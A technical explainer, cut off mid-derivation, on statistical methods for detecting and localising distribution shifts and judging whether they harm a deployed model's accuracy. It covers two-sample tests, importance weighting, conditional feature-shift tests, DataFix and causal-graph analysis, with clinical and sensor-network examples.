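# Detecting and localising distribution shifts that affect a model's performance

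## Distribution shift, model error and the questions a monitor can ask

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to validate a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. Shifts are common because populations age, laboratories buy new equipment and customers change their habits. Some shifts make a model's predictions worse, many make no practical difference, and a few make the predictions better. The people who run a model usually see its inputs immediately but the true outcomes much later, if at all, so they have to judge on incomplete evidence whether a shift matters and where it came from.

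Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health-care provider, uses a model with 48 input features to predict which chronic patients will be hospitalised within a year, and schedules nursing follow-up according to the predicted risk. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), Clalit trained the model on data from 2018, tested it on data from 2019 and then monitored the inputs. In mid-2023 the monitor flagged one feature, the patient's last value of lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), a blood measurement. The shift was real and came from a new testing kit that Clalit's laboratories had adopted in March. To gauge the consequences, Clalit ran the model retrospectively with and without a correction for the kit. By 18 months, the absolute risk score would have moved by more than 0.1% for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than 1% for about 1% of patients. These figures don't measure how many more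 predictions were wrong, because each true outcome takes a year of follow-up.

A model's outputs can also change sharply without showing whether its accuracy has changed. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used early-warning system, as COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% between three weeks before the hospitals' first case and three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. But the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so more alerts may have been appropriate. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate accuracy, and the counts alone are consistent with either appropriate alerts or a less accurate model.

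Late labels are common outside medicine too. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give three cases: a bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a chargeback, a subscription service counts a customer as lost only after a period of inactivity, and a loan defaults months after the lending decision. For predicting deaths in hospital, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, conclude that waiting for a visible fall in performance is impractical, and they monitor the data instead. That is a reasonable response to missing labels, but it measures change in the data rather than the model's performance.

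### Source, target and risk

Let X stand for a model's inputs, Y for the label (the true outcome) and f(X) for the prediction. The *source* is the distribution of X and Y on which the engineers validated the model, and the *target* is the distribution it meets in deployment. A *loss* function ℓ scores each prediction against its label; the simplest gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The *risk* is the expected loss under a given distribution:

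R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

With the 0/1 loss, the risk is the error rate. Engineers cannot observe the risk directly, so they estimate it by the average loss over a labelled sample.

The usual taxonomy classifies shifts by which part of the joint distribution changes. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a clinic may begin to see older patients, but a patient with given characteristics is as likely to be ill as before. Under *label shift*, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same, as when flu season brings more cases of flu and each case has the usual symptoms. Under *concept shift*, P(Y|X) changes. If psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, the same patient may receive a different label.

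Terminology varies. As *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes, researchers on data streams often use "concept drift" for any change in distribution, and "prior probability shift" is another name for label shift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept drift" more narrowly, for a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same. Real shifts often change both P(X) and P(Y|X), so it is more useful to define concept drift as any change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes.

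None of these categories settles whether a shift does damage. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose that the distinction that should govern alarms is between harmful and benign shifts. A shift is *harmful* if

R_target > R_source + ε

where ε is a tolerance that the operator chooses in advance, and *benign* otherwise. Shifts that improve the model therefore count as benign. One of their illustrations is a label shift in which the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. The two classes form round clouds of points, each with a standard deviation of 1 and with centres four units apart. A classifier that draws its boundary halfway between the centres errs on about 2.3% of either class, so its risk is about 2.3% whatever the mix.

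### Four questions and their data

An operator who suspects a shift may want to know four different things.

| Question | Object of study | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| Has the distribution changed? | Source and target distributions | Inputs from both; labels from both as well, if the test is to cover P(Y\|X) |
| In which variables? | The distribution of each variable, alone or given others | The same data, and usually a model of each conditional distribution |
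| Has the risk risen? | R_target against R_source | Labels from both, or an assumption that stands in for the target labels |
| Which change raised it? | The part of R_target − R_source due to each shift | Usually labelled data from both, and a list of candidate shifts |

Dolin and colleagues use one hypothesis test for a change in the data and, if that change is significant, a second for a loss of performance. This order is safe only if the first test uses labels. A test on inputs alone would miss a concept shift that leaves their distribution unchanged, so the monitor would never check the model's risk.

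### Two-sample tests

The two-sample test is the standard tool for checking whether a distribution has changed. It starts from a null hypothesis, p_source = p_target, and computes a single number, the test statistic, from samples of the two distributions. For one continuous variable, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution curves. If 40% of source values and 55% of target values lie below some point, and the gap is no wider anywhere else, the statistic is 0.15. The *p-value* is the probability of a statistic at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true, and the test raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a threshold α.

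That threshold sets the *false alarm rate*, the probability of an alarm when the null hypothesis is true; 5% is a common choice. *Power* is the probability of an alarm when the null hypothesis is false. Power grows with the size of the shift and of the samples, so the absence of an alarm on a small sample is only weak evidence of stability, and a very large sample can trigger an alarm over a trivial difference.

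Testing many variables makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a monitor tests 48 features, as many as Clalit's model has, each at the 5% level, and that the features are independent and none has changed. The probability of at least one alarm is then 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or about 91%. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) applies the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold α by the number of tests K and rejects the null hypothesis only if the smallest p-value is below α/K. With 48 features, the threshold drops from 0.05 to about 0.001. The correction is valid even if the features are dependent, but it reduces power, so a modest shift in a single feature becomes harder to detect.

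A test for harm has a different null hypothesis, R_target ≤ R_source + ε, so it counts different alarms as false. An alarm raised by a benign shift is correct in a test of p_source = p_target but false in a test of the risk. A distribution test with a low false alarm rate can therefore still raise many alarms that need no response.

### Factoring a distribution along a causal graph

To say where a shift lies, one has to split the joint distribution into parts. A causal graph gives one way to do it. Its arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences, without loops, and the joint distribution becomes a product with one factor for each variable:

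P(V₁, …, V_d) = P(V₁ | parents of V₁) × … × P(V_d | parents of V_d)

The parents of a variable are its direct causes, and each factor is a *mechanism*. A much simplified graph for the Clalit case might contain age A, tissue damage D, the recorded LDH value M and hospitalisation H. Age influences tissue damage and hospitalisation, and tissue damage influences both the LDH reading and hospitalisation, so that

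P(A, D, M, H) = P(A) P(D|A) P(M|D) P(H|A, D)

Of the four factors, the new kit changes only P(M|D). An epidemic that damages tissue would change P(D|A), and an ageing membership would change P(A). Any of these changes would shift the distribution of recorded LDH values, so a flag on that feature does not identify the cause.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, point out that a change in one mechanism also alters the distributions of the variables downstream of it. Testing each variable separately can therefore raise several alarms for a single cause, and some methods instead test each variable given all the others. Zhang and colleagues search the mechanisms for the shift that raised the risk. Their approach requires a known graph in which every variable is observed, a demanding condition that would not hold here because tissue damage is unobserved. The model's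 only inputs are A and M, and P(H|A, M) changes with the kit because the same reading now corresponds to a different degree of damage, so for the model a change of instrument is partly a concept shift.

### Importance weights

If the shift is a pure covariate shift, labelled source data are enough to calculate the target risk. The method is to give each source record a weight equal to the ratio of the two input densities:

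w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

R_target = E_source[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)]

The first formula needs inputs from both distributions, and the second uses labels only from the source. The identity holds because the expected loss at each value of x is the same in both distributions, so only the frequency of each x needs correcting.

Suppose a model serves two groups of people and its only input is group membership. It errs on 5% of group A and 20% of group B. In the source the groups are equally common, so the risk is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%. In the target the mix is 80% A and 20% B. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists a change in the proportions of sub-populations as sub-population shift; here it is also a covariate shift. The weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for group A and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for group B. A validation set of 1,000 source records would contain about 25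 errors from A and 100 from B. After weighting, each group's errors count as 40, so the estimated target risk is 80/1,000, or 8%.

The risk has fallen by more than a third, yet a two-sample test would almost certainly raise an alarm. If samples of 100 from each distribution had exactly these proportions, the p-value would be below 0.0001.

Measures of distance between distributions do no better as a guide to harm. *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is also the largest difference that the two distributions assign to any one event:

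TV = ½ Σ |p_target(x) − p_source(x)|

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average, over the target, of the logarithm of the importance weight:

KL(p_target ‖ p_source) = Σ p_target(x) log[p_target(x) / p_source(x)]

For the move to 80/20, the total variation is 0.30 and the KL divergence is about 0.19 with natural logarithms. A move to 20% A and 80% B gives the same two values but raises the risk to 17%. Neither measure depends on the loss, so neither can distinguish a move towards the easy group from a move towards the hard one.

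In practice nobody knows the densities, so a common method is to estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, as Dive into Deep Learning explains in *Environment and Distribution Shift*. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each, its odds that an input came from the target estimate that input's weight. For example, if 80 of the 130 people in group A come from the target and 50 from the source, their weight is 80/50, or 1.6. The method also needs *overlapping support*, meaning that every input that can occur in the target could also have occurred in the source. If a group C appears that the source never contained, its weight is infinite and no labelled record can represent it. Inputs that are much rarer in the source than in the target also cause trouble, because a few records with huge weights can dominate the average. Engineers often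 cap the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias. Leest and colleagues set the cap at 5 in their main experiments.

The assumption about P(Y|X) is harder to check because checking it requires target labels. Suppose the mix moves to 80/20 as before, but the error rate in group A also rises from 5% to 15%. The true risk is now 16%, but the estimate is still 8% because the weights have not changed. In the textbook's extreme case, the inputs keep their distribution and every label flips, so all weights equal 1 and the unlabelled data look the same as before. Without some assumption about how the labels can change, no method can estimate the risk from unlabelled data.

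Leest and colleagues measured how a wrong assumption can affect performance estimates, using a model that predicts which users of a music-streaming service will cancel. They scored the model by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. When they raised the share of less active users, importance weighting estimated F1 with an average error of 0.01, compared with 0.12 for an estimate that assumed no change. They then simulated a failed join between database tables, which set the recorded activity of a random half of the users to zero. In this case, the error was 0.16 with importance weighting and 0.09 when assuming no change. Many of the users with zero recorded activity were still listening and had no particular reason to leave, but importance weighting treated them like the inactive users in the source data.

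## Tests that ask whether one variable has shifted given all the others

A sensor's readings can look normal on their own even when their relation to the readings of surrounding sensors has changed. *Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2021) presents a test for locating such sensors in a network where an attacker has taken over some of them. The operator has a clean sample from the source distribution p and a recent sample from the target distribution q, and wants to know which sensors to inspect or reset.

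Suppose the attacker replays yesterday's readings from a vibration sensor. The replayed values have the usual distribution, so a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on that sensor alone does not detect the replay. But a second sensor on the same machine still responds to today's vibrations. Suppose each sensor reads "high" half the time and the two normally agree in 90% of readings. During the replay, the first sensor still reads "high" half the time, but when the second sensor reads "high", the chance that the first does too drops from 90% to 50%.

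The test therefore compares full conditionals. For sensor j, the null hypothesis is

H₀: q(x_j | x_−j) = p(x_j | x_−j) for every x_−j

where x_j is the reading of sensor j and x_−j stands for the readings of all the others. Kulinski and colleagues assume that the attacker can observe and control only some of the sensors. An attacker who controlled the whole network could replay everything at once and leave every relation intact.

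The same null hypothesis applies to any table of data. If the operator has true labels, the label can be one of the variables, and its full conditional is P(Y|X). Without a label column, the tests cover only relations among the inputs.

### Measuring the change in a full conditional

Kulinski and colleagues summarise the change for sensor j in one number, the *expected conditional distance*:

γ_j = E[φ(p(x_j | x_−j), q(x_j | x_−j))]

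Here φ is a measure of distance between two distributions, and the expectation is taken over readings of the other sensors. The experiments approximate this expectation with 30 such readings from the source sample and 30 from the target sample. Because of the averaging, a change that appears only under a rare combination of the other readings adds little to γ_j, even though it makes the null hypothesis false.

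Computing γ_j requires estimating two conditional distributions from finite samples. The nearest-neighbour estimator makes no assumption about their shape. For a given x_−j, it finds the k records in each sample whose readings from the other sensors are closest to x_−j, then compares the two sets of x_j values with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. With many sensors, even the closest records may be far from x_−j, in which case their x_j values come from a mixture of different conditions.

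The alternative is to fit a density model to each sample. A multivariate Gaussian has a formula for each full conditional, so one can draw values from the two fitted conditionals (1,000 from each in the experiments) and compare them with the same statistic. Deep density models, which are neural networks that output a record's probability density, can fit more complicated data but have no such formula. To approximate each conditional, one would have to hold x_−j fixed, evaluate the joint density at M values of x_j and rescale the results, for each of the d sensors.

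Kulinski and colleagues avoid that work by comparing gradients. By the definition of conditional probability,

log p(x_j | x_−j) = log p(x) − log p(x_−j)

The last term does not contain x_j, so it disappears when one differentiates with respect to x_j:

∂/∂x_j log p(x_j | x_−j) = ∂/∂x_j log p(x)

The right-hand side is the j-th component of the gradient of the joint log density. One gradient therefore contains the derivative for every full conditional, and a neural network can compute this gradient in a single forward and backward pass. The statistic for sensor j is the average squared difference between the j-th components of the two models' gradients, a form of the *Fisher divergence*.

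This shortcut requires continuous variables with a smooth density, and it can miss some shifts. If a sensor's readings fall into two clumps with almost nothing between them, a change in the share of readings in each clump only adds a constant to the log density inside a clump, so the gradient there hardly changes.

### Bootstrap, detection and localisation

Two samples from the same distribution never give identical estimates, so γ_j is above zero even without an attack. Kulinski and colleagues use a *bootstrap* to estimate how large it can get by chance. They pool the source and target samples, draw two new samples from the pool, refit the models and recompute all the statistics. Since both new samples come from the same pool, any distance between them is due to chance. They repeat this many times to get a distribution of the values γ_j takes by chance for each sensor.

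The detection stage compares each γ_j with its own chance distribution. With 25 sensors and an overall threshold of 5%, the Bonferroni correction requires a statistic above the 99.8th percentile of that distribution. If any sensor's statistic exceeds that percentile, the operator gets an alarm. The localisation stage then names the sensor with the largest γ_j or, if the operator can inspect k sensors, the k largest. This stage has no significance level, so the 5% does not limit how often it names the wrong sensor.

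It may seem simpler to name every sensor that passes its threshold, but a replay attack makes the null hypothesis false for innocent sensors too. Take two sensors whose readings have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let the attacker replay the first. In the source model, the first component of the gradient is −(x₁ − ρx₂)/(1 − ρ²). After the attack, the correlation is zero and the component is −x₁. The difference between them is

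ρ(x₂ − ρx₁)/(1 − ρ²)

For the second sensor, the difference is the same expression with x₁ and x₂ exchanged. Its average square is the same, so the two statistics are equal. The test can detect the broken relation but can't identify which sensor broke it. Kulinski and colleagues acknowledge that no method could identify the responsible sensor out of two without prior knowledge.

With more sensors, the null hypothesis is false for the attacked sensor and for every sensor that directly depends on it given the rest. That means three sensors in a ring, or all of them in a network where every sensor has a direct link to every other. Choosing the sensor with the largest statistic is a reasonable heuristic, because the attacked sensor has lost all its links while each neighbour has lost only one, but it isn't a formal test of which sensor the attacker controls.

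A second difficulty is that the bootstrap draws both samples from one pool. This simulates a case where no sensor has changed, but the null hypothesis for sensor j allows the other sensors to change. If they do change and the density model is wrong, the test can flag a variable whose full conditional is the same as before. Suppose C equals B² plus noise, and B has a normal distribution. A Gaussian model fits a straight line to this relation, with a slope of twice the mean of B. If the mean of B moves from 0 to 1, the fitted slope moves from 0 to 2, and the test would flag C although P(C|B) has not changed.

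A better model would solve this particular case, but there is no model-free solution. If a column Z records whether each row came from the source or the target, the null hypothesis is that x_j is independent of Z given x_−j. In *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) prove that, when the conditioning variables are continuous, a test whose false alarm rate stays below α for every pair of distributions satisfying the null hypothesis has power of at most α against every alternative. Such a test is no better than raising an alarm at random with probability α. This is because no two records share exactly the same x_−j, and without some smoothness assumption, records at nearby points provide no information about each other.

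The theorem doesn't apply to categorical variables, since one can compare records that match exactly on the other variables. In practice this doesn't help much when there are many variables. With 25 two-state sensors, testing one means matching records on the other 24, which have 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, possible combinations of states.

A usable test must therefore rely on assumptions about how the conditional distributions behave. Lee and colleagues offer two methods. The first converts any existing test of conditional independence into a comparison of conditional distributions, and requires the same assumptions as that test. The second weights one sample so that its conditioning variables match those of the other, then compares the joint distributions. It works only if the estimated weights are accurate. More recently, *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models*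 (2026) used trained generative models to represent the conditional distributions and gave conditions under which the false alarm rate remains correct. The test also detects changes in variance and dependence that leave the conditional means unchanged. Its performance in finite samples can depend on the generator's architecture, the number of generated samples and several other choices, and the theory does not yet establish when modern generators meet its conditions.

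### Results on simulated sensors

Kulinski and colleagues simulated 25 sensors with four patterns of direct links: every pair, a ring, a grid and a random graph. Each sensor's readings clustered at the two ends of their range, so the Gaussian models were deliberately wrong. The experiments varied the *mutual information* between the middle sensor and the other 24, which measures how much the others reveal about it and is zero when it is independent of them. If it was computed with natural logarithms, a value of 0.2 means that the others explain about 33% of the variance of the Gaussian variable underlying the middle sensor, and a value of 0.01 means that they explain about 2%.

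In the main experiment, the attacker replayed one sensor in half of the trials and none in the other half. A method succeeded only if it raised an alarm and named the right sensor. *Precision* is the share of alarms that were successes, and *recall* is the share of attacks in which the method succeeded. The table gives precision, then recall, averaged over the four patterns.

| Mutual information | Gaussian model, gradient | Gaussian model, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Nearest neighbours | Each sensor alone |
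|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.82 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 / 0.86 | 0.92 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 / 0.55 | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.56 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.61 / 0.13 | 0.58 / 0.10 | 0.48 / 0.36 | 0.25 / 0.00 |
| Seconds per test | 0.044 | 1.408 | 2.246 | 0.200 |

The marginal tests, which look at one sensor at a time, had near-zero recall because of how the attack was simulated. Kulinski and colleagues simulated the replay by shuffling the attacked sensor's column in the target sample. This changes only the order of the values, so a test that looks only at that column gives the same result with or without the attack. The comparison shows that marginal tests can't find a replay, but it gives little evidence about how well they find faults that change a sensor's own distribution, such as a miscalibration.

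Among the conditional tests, the gradient test was more than 30 times as fast as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and usually at least as accurate. The performance of all the conditional tests depends on how strongly the sensors are related. At a mutual information of 0.01, the gradient test missed 87% of attacks, and about four in ten of its alarms were false or named the wrong sensor. The nearest-neighbour test had higher recall at this level, but more than half of its alarms were wrong.

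Part of the loss comes from having to search for the shifted sensor. When Kulinski and colleagues specified in advance which sensor to check, the gradient test's recall at a mutual information of 0.05 was 0.88, compared with 0.55 when it had to find the sensor among 25. Searching requires a stricter threshold and can also pick the wrong sensor.

Localisation was harder still with three attacked sensors, even though the method was given that number. At a mutual information of 0.2, the gradient test detected practically every attack. Of the sensors it flagged, 71% to 74% were under attack in the three regular patterns, but only 44% in the random graph. Random picks would be correct 12% of the time. In the random graph, each pair of sensors had a 10% chance of a link, so about 8% of sensors had no links (0.9²⁴). Replaying one of these sensors leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so no test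 can detect it. This probably explains some of the random graph's lower figure.

### Results on real time series

In a live network, the target sample is a window of recent readings that slides forward in time. Kulinski and colleagues repeated the simulation with windows of 200 to 1,000 readings and three attacked sensors. In the network with all possible links, the shortest window gave the best precision for detection, 0.87 against 0.60 for the longest. But localisation was poor with short windows, with recall of 0.21 for 200 readings against 0.76 for 1,000, so an operator can't optimise both with a single window.

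The real datasets recorded household energy use, gas-sensor readings and daily COVID-19 deaths in ten US jurisdictions. Kulinski and colleagues again replayed a randomly chosen variable in half of the trials. On all three datasets, the basic gradient test raised an alarm in every trial, giving a detection recall of 100% and a precision of 50%. Weather, household routines and the course of the epidemic change from one window to the next, so the two samples differ even without an attack. The test correctly rejected equal distributions, but its alarms did not distinguish trials with an attack from those without one.

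Kulinski and colleagues then changed the bootstrap to resample pairs of consecutive windows from clean historical data, rather than individual readings from a pool, so that the threshold allowed for ordinary change over time. This raised the threshold so much that recall fell to 9% on the energy data, 2% on the gas data and zero on the COVID-19 data. A deep density model brought detection recall on the energy data back to 63%, with 55% precision, but it identified the right variable in only 4% of attacks.

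Shuffling each dataset's records in time removes trends but keeps the relations between variables, so it shows how much of the difficulty comes from natural change. On the shuffled gas data, the deep model detected every attack with a precision of 98% and found the right variable in 70% of cases. The COVID-19 data are a rather artificial test, shuffled or not, because about 10,000 of the "readings" are half-hourly values that Kulinski and colleagues interpolated from daily counts.

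NeurIPS published the reviews of *Feature Shift Detection* (2020). One reviewer called the real-data experiments very preliminary. Another noted that the time-series results were sensitive to window size and that flexible density models need many samples, which could reduce the power of the tests. Kulinski and colleagues responded with the deep-model experiments, but these do not remove the concern about small samples. Fitting the model may require a long window, but a longer window contains more natural change.

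### Locating variables with a classifier

One can also look for the variables that a classifier needs in order to tell the source from the target. Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction*, define the shifted variables as the smallest set whose removal makes the remaining data follow the same distribution in both samples. Their system, DataFix, searches for this set in four steps:

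1. Train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to tell source records from target records.
2. Estimate the total variation distance from the forest's accuracy on records held out of training.
3. Remove the variables that contributed most to the forest's decisions, and more of them when the distance is large.
4. Repeat until the estimated distance is at most 0.02, half of the variables are gone or no variable qualifies for removal.

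DataFix then places the final cut at the point where removing more variables barely reduced the distance. This restores variables that the loop had removed unnecessarily.

The estimate in the second step is twice the *balanced accuracy* (the average of the accuracies on source and on target records) minus 1. In the earlier example of groups A and B, whose mix moved from 50/50 to 80/20, the best classifier assigns everyone in A to the target and everyone in B to the source. It is right for 80% of target records and 50% of source records, so the balanced accuracy is 65% and the distance is 0.30, the same as the formula gave.

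Barrabés and colleagues tested DataFix on real and simulated datasets of up to 198,473 variables, after corrupting 5%, 10% or 25% of the variables in the target half. DataFix had the highest average F1 score, even when the conditional tests received the true number of corrupted variables and DataFix did not. It also scored highest for every type of corruption except the one that replaced categorical values with nearest-neighbour predictions. Selection methods that examine one variable at a time failed completely when the corruption changed only correlations, which confirms on a wider range of data the weakness that marginal tests showed on the simulated sensors.

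DataFix retrains its forests for every comparison and can take hours. Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Shift Localization Network*, replaced the loop with a neural network, FSL-Net, which estimates the probability that each variable has shifted. They trained it on 1,350 datasets with simulated corruptions, and it needs no further training to compare a new pair of datasets. On the DataFix benchmark, FSL-Net was about as accurate as DataFix and about 36 times faster on average, and it clearly outperformed the conditional tests. It missed two types of very small perturbation that DataFix handled better. A lower probability threshold might help, but would presumably produce more false flags.

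Both benchmarks are limited because Barrabés and colleagues corrupted chosen columns of a finished table, which left the other columns unchanged. This is realistic for a faulty sensor or a conversion error, but not for a change in the world that spreads from one variable to others. The methods give different answers for changes that spread in this way.

### Which variables a flag picks out

Kulinski and colleagues assume that sensor values don't cause one another. This is plausible for thermometers, but not for medical records, where age influences disease, disease influences treatment and treatment influences later test results. When variables do influence one another, a variable's full conditional can change even though the variable is still generated exactly as before.

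The reason lies in the factorisation of the joint distribution into mechanisms. To get the full conditional of x_j, one fixes all the other variables and keeps the factors that contain x_j. The rest cancel. What remains is

P(x_j | x_−j) ∝ P(x_j | parents of x_j) × ∏ P(x_k | parents of x_k)

where the product runs over the children of x_j, the variables that it directly influences. A variable thus appears in its own mechanism and in the mechanism of each child. Conversely, the mechanism of one variable contains that variable and its direct causes. If a single mechanism changes, tests of full conditionals will generally flag the variable it generates and that variable's direct causes. Marginal tests will generally flag the variable and its descendants, because the change spreads downstream.

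The chain A → B → C, where each variable is 0 or 1, shows the difference. In the source, A equals 1 with probability 0.5. B equals 1 with probability 0.8 when A = 1 and 0.2 when A = 0, and C equals 1 with probability 0.9 when B = 1 and 0.1 when B = 0. In the target, P(B=1|A=1) falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the other probabilities listed here stay the same.

| Variable | Its mechanism | Marginal probability of 1 | An entry of its full conditional |
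|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same | 0.50 → 0.50 | P(A=1\|B=1): 0.80 → 0.67 |
| B | Changed | 0.50 → 0.30 | P(B=1\|A=1, C=1): 0.97 → 0.86 |
| C | Same | 0.50 → 0.34 | P(C=1\|B=1): 0.90 → 0.90 |

A and C are independent given B, so the entries for A and C need only B as a condition. The conditional tests flag A and B, and the marginal tests flag B and C. The flag on A is correct because its full conditional has changed, so a record with B = 1 is now weaker evidence that A = 1. But an engineer who looked for a fault in how A arises or enters the database would find nothing.

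In this example, only B is on both lists. When a single mechanism changes, its variable is the only one on both lists, provided that every variable is in the data and each affected distribution shifts enough to detect, because a direct cause of that variable can't also be its descendant. The rule can fail when several mechanisms change. If the mechanisms of A and C change but B's does not, the marginal tests still flag B because it is a descendant of A, and the conditional tests flag it because it is a cause of C.

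DataFix's definition gives yet another answer: the smallest set to remove is B and C, because only A has the same distribution in both samples. When a sensor is replayed, however, the remaining sensors keep their joint distribution, so the definition selects only the attacked one. Classifier-based localisation therefore suits corrupted columns, but it attributes downstream changes to the downstream variables.

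Hinder, Jakob and Hammer (2020), in *Analysis of Drifting Features*, derive the same rule for full conditionals differently, by adding time to the causal graph as a variable T with an arrow to each variable whose mechanism changes. A variable's full conditional changes if the variable still depends on T given all the others, which can happen only for T's children and those children's other parents. In one of their examples, someone heats a sealed cylinder of gas. Temperature and pressure both rise, but the relation of pressure to temperature stays the same, so the test flags only temperature. The test gives the desired answer here because temperature has no measured cause that could be wrongly flagged.

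Hinder and colleagues call the flagged variables "drift inducing", a name that fits temperature in the cylinder but not A in the chain. They also tested how well two algorithms recover the flagged set from 10,000 records of randomly generated networks. Across the six kinds of network, the more accurate algorithm had an F1 of at least 0.98 for variables with no change, but only 0.46 to 0.81 for the drift-inducing variables. So it is difficult to separate the flagged variables from those whose shifts they explain, even when the graph contains every variable.

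Unobserved variables make these tests flag more variables. If Clalit's data included tissue damage, the tests would respond to the new laboratory kit by flagging the LDH reading and its direct cause, tissue damage. Without that column, the recorded variables are indirect evidence about the damage. The kit then changes both what a given LDH reading implies about hospitalisation and which age it is typical of, so age, LDH and hospitalisation all have new full conditionals. The marginal test would flag only the LDH reading, which is correct in this case.

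Tests of full conditionals are most informative when a fault breaks the relation between one variable and the rest, as happens when a variable's old values are replayed. When a mechanism in a causal system changes, a flag narrows the search to the mechanisms that involve the flagged variable. It doesn't show which of them changed or whether the change affects the model's predictions.

### Duplicate variables and the positivity condition

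Full conditionals can also stay the same while the joint distribution changes. Suppose two binary columns, X₁ and X₂, are identical, and the share of records in which both equal 1 rises from 30% to 70%. In both samples, X₁ always equals 1 when X₂ = 1 and never does when X₂ = 0, and the same holds with the columns exchanged. Both null hypotheses are therefore true, and even a perfect test of either would not detect the shift, however large the samples. A test of either column's marginal distribution would detect it easily.

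Real tables commonly contain columns that are exactly determined by other columns. A database may hold a measurement in two units, or a total next to the parts that add up to it. The same dependence arises when engineers represent a category by a set of indicators, of which exactly one equals 1. Each indicator is then determined by the others, so the category frequencies can change in any way without altering the full conditional of any single indicator.

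Adding noise to the copies removes the blind spot in principle, but the conditional test remains weak. Suppose X₁ and X₂ each copy a hidden value, and each copy is wrong independently in 5% of records. If the hidden value equals 1 in 30% of source records and 70% of target records, the marginal probability P(X₁=1) rises from 0.32 to 0.68. But P(X₁=1|X₂=1) rises only from 0.85 to 0.93, and P(X₁=1|X₂=0) from 0.07 to 0.15. A marginal test would need roughly 26 records from each distribution to detect the change with 80% power at the 5% level, while a test of the full conditional would need about 310.

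*Positivity*, the condition that every combination of values has a probability above zero, rules out the exact blind spot. Dahal and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *A Conditional-Distribution Framework for Validating Synthetic Multivariate Data*, state that if two distributions over variables with finitely many values both satisfy positivity and all their full conditionals agree, the distributions are identical. Any shift between two such distributions must therefore change at least one full conditional.

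The proof uses *Brook's lemma*, which rebuilds the joint distribution by changing one variable at a time. For two variables and the starting point (0, 0), it gives

P(1,1)/P(0,0) = [P(X₁=1|X₂=0)/P(X₁=0|X₂=0)] × [P(X₂=1|X₁=1)/P(X₂=0|X₁=1)]

The first bracket moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and the second from (1, 0) to (1, 1). Every factor is part of a full conditional. Repeating this for each combination fixes all the probabilities relative to P(0,0), and P(0,0) itself follows because they must add up to 1.

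For the noisy copies, the formula gives a ratio of about 0.43 in the source and 2.32 in the target, so the full conditionals contain the whole shift. For exact copies, the intermediate point (1, 0) never occurs, so the first bracket is zero, the second divides by zero, and the product is undefined. The full conditionals then don't link the records with two 0s to the records with two 1s, so the relative frequency of the two groups can take any value.

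Hinder and colleagues need a similar condition, a density that is positive everywhere, to guarantee that there is only one way to divide variables into inducing and following. When two columns are exact copies, either can account for the change in the other. Such columns can be merged into one variable before testing. Near-copies need marginal tests as well as conditional ones, because positivity guarantees that a full conditional changes but not that the change is large enough to detect.

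## Why a located shift does not show an effect on performance

Even a perfect test of full conditionals, which flagged exactly the variables whose full conditionals had changed, would not show whether the model makes more errors than before. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to the test of Kulinski and colleagues, which locates shifted variables but cannot identify the ones that matter for performance. Larger samples or better density models would not help, because the flags and the risk depend on different things.

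### What the flags and the risk depend on

The result of the test depends only on the source distribution p and the target distribution q. The null hypothesis of Kulinski and colleagues compares two conditional distributions, and their statistic γ_j averages a distance between them, so neither includes a prediction or a loss. The density models in the gradient test describe the sensor readings, not the behaviour of the deployed model. DataFix, the classifier-based method of Barrabés and colleagues, takes its importance scores from the random forest that separates source records from target records. A high score therefore means that a variable helps to tell the two samples apart, but the deployed model may not use that variable.

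The change in risk depends on p and q too, but also on the model f and the loss ℓ:

R_target − R_source = ∫ ℓ(f(x), y) [q(x, y) − p(x, y)] dx dy

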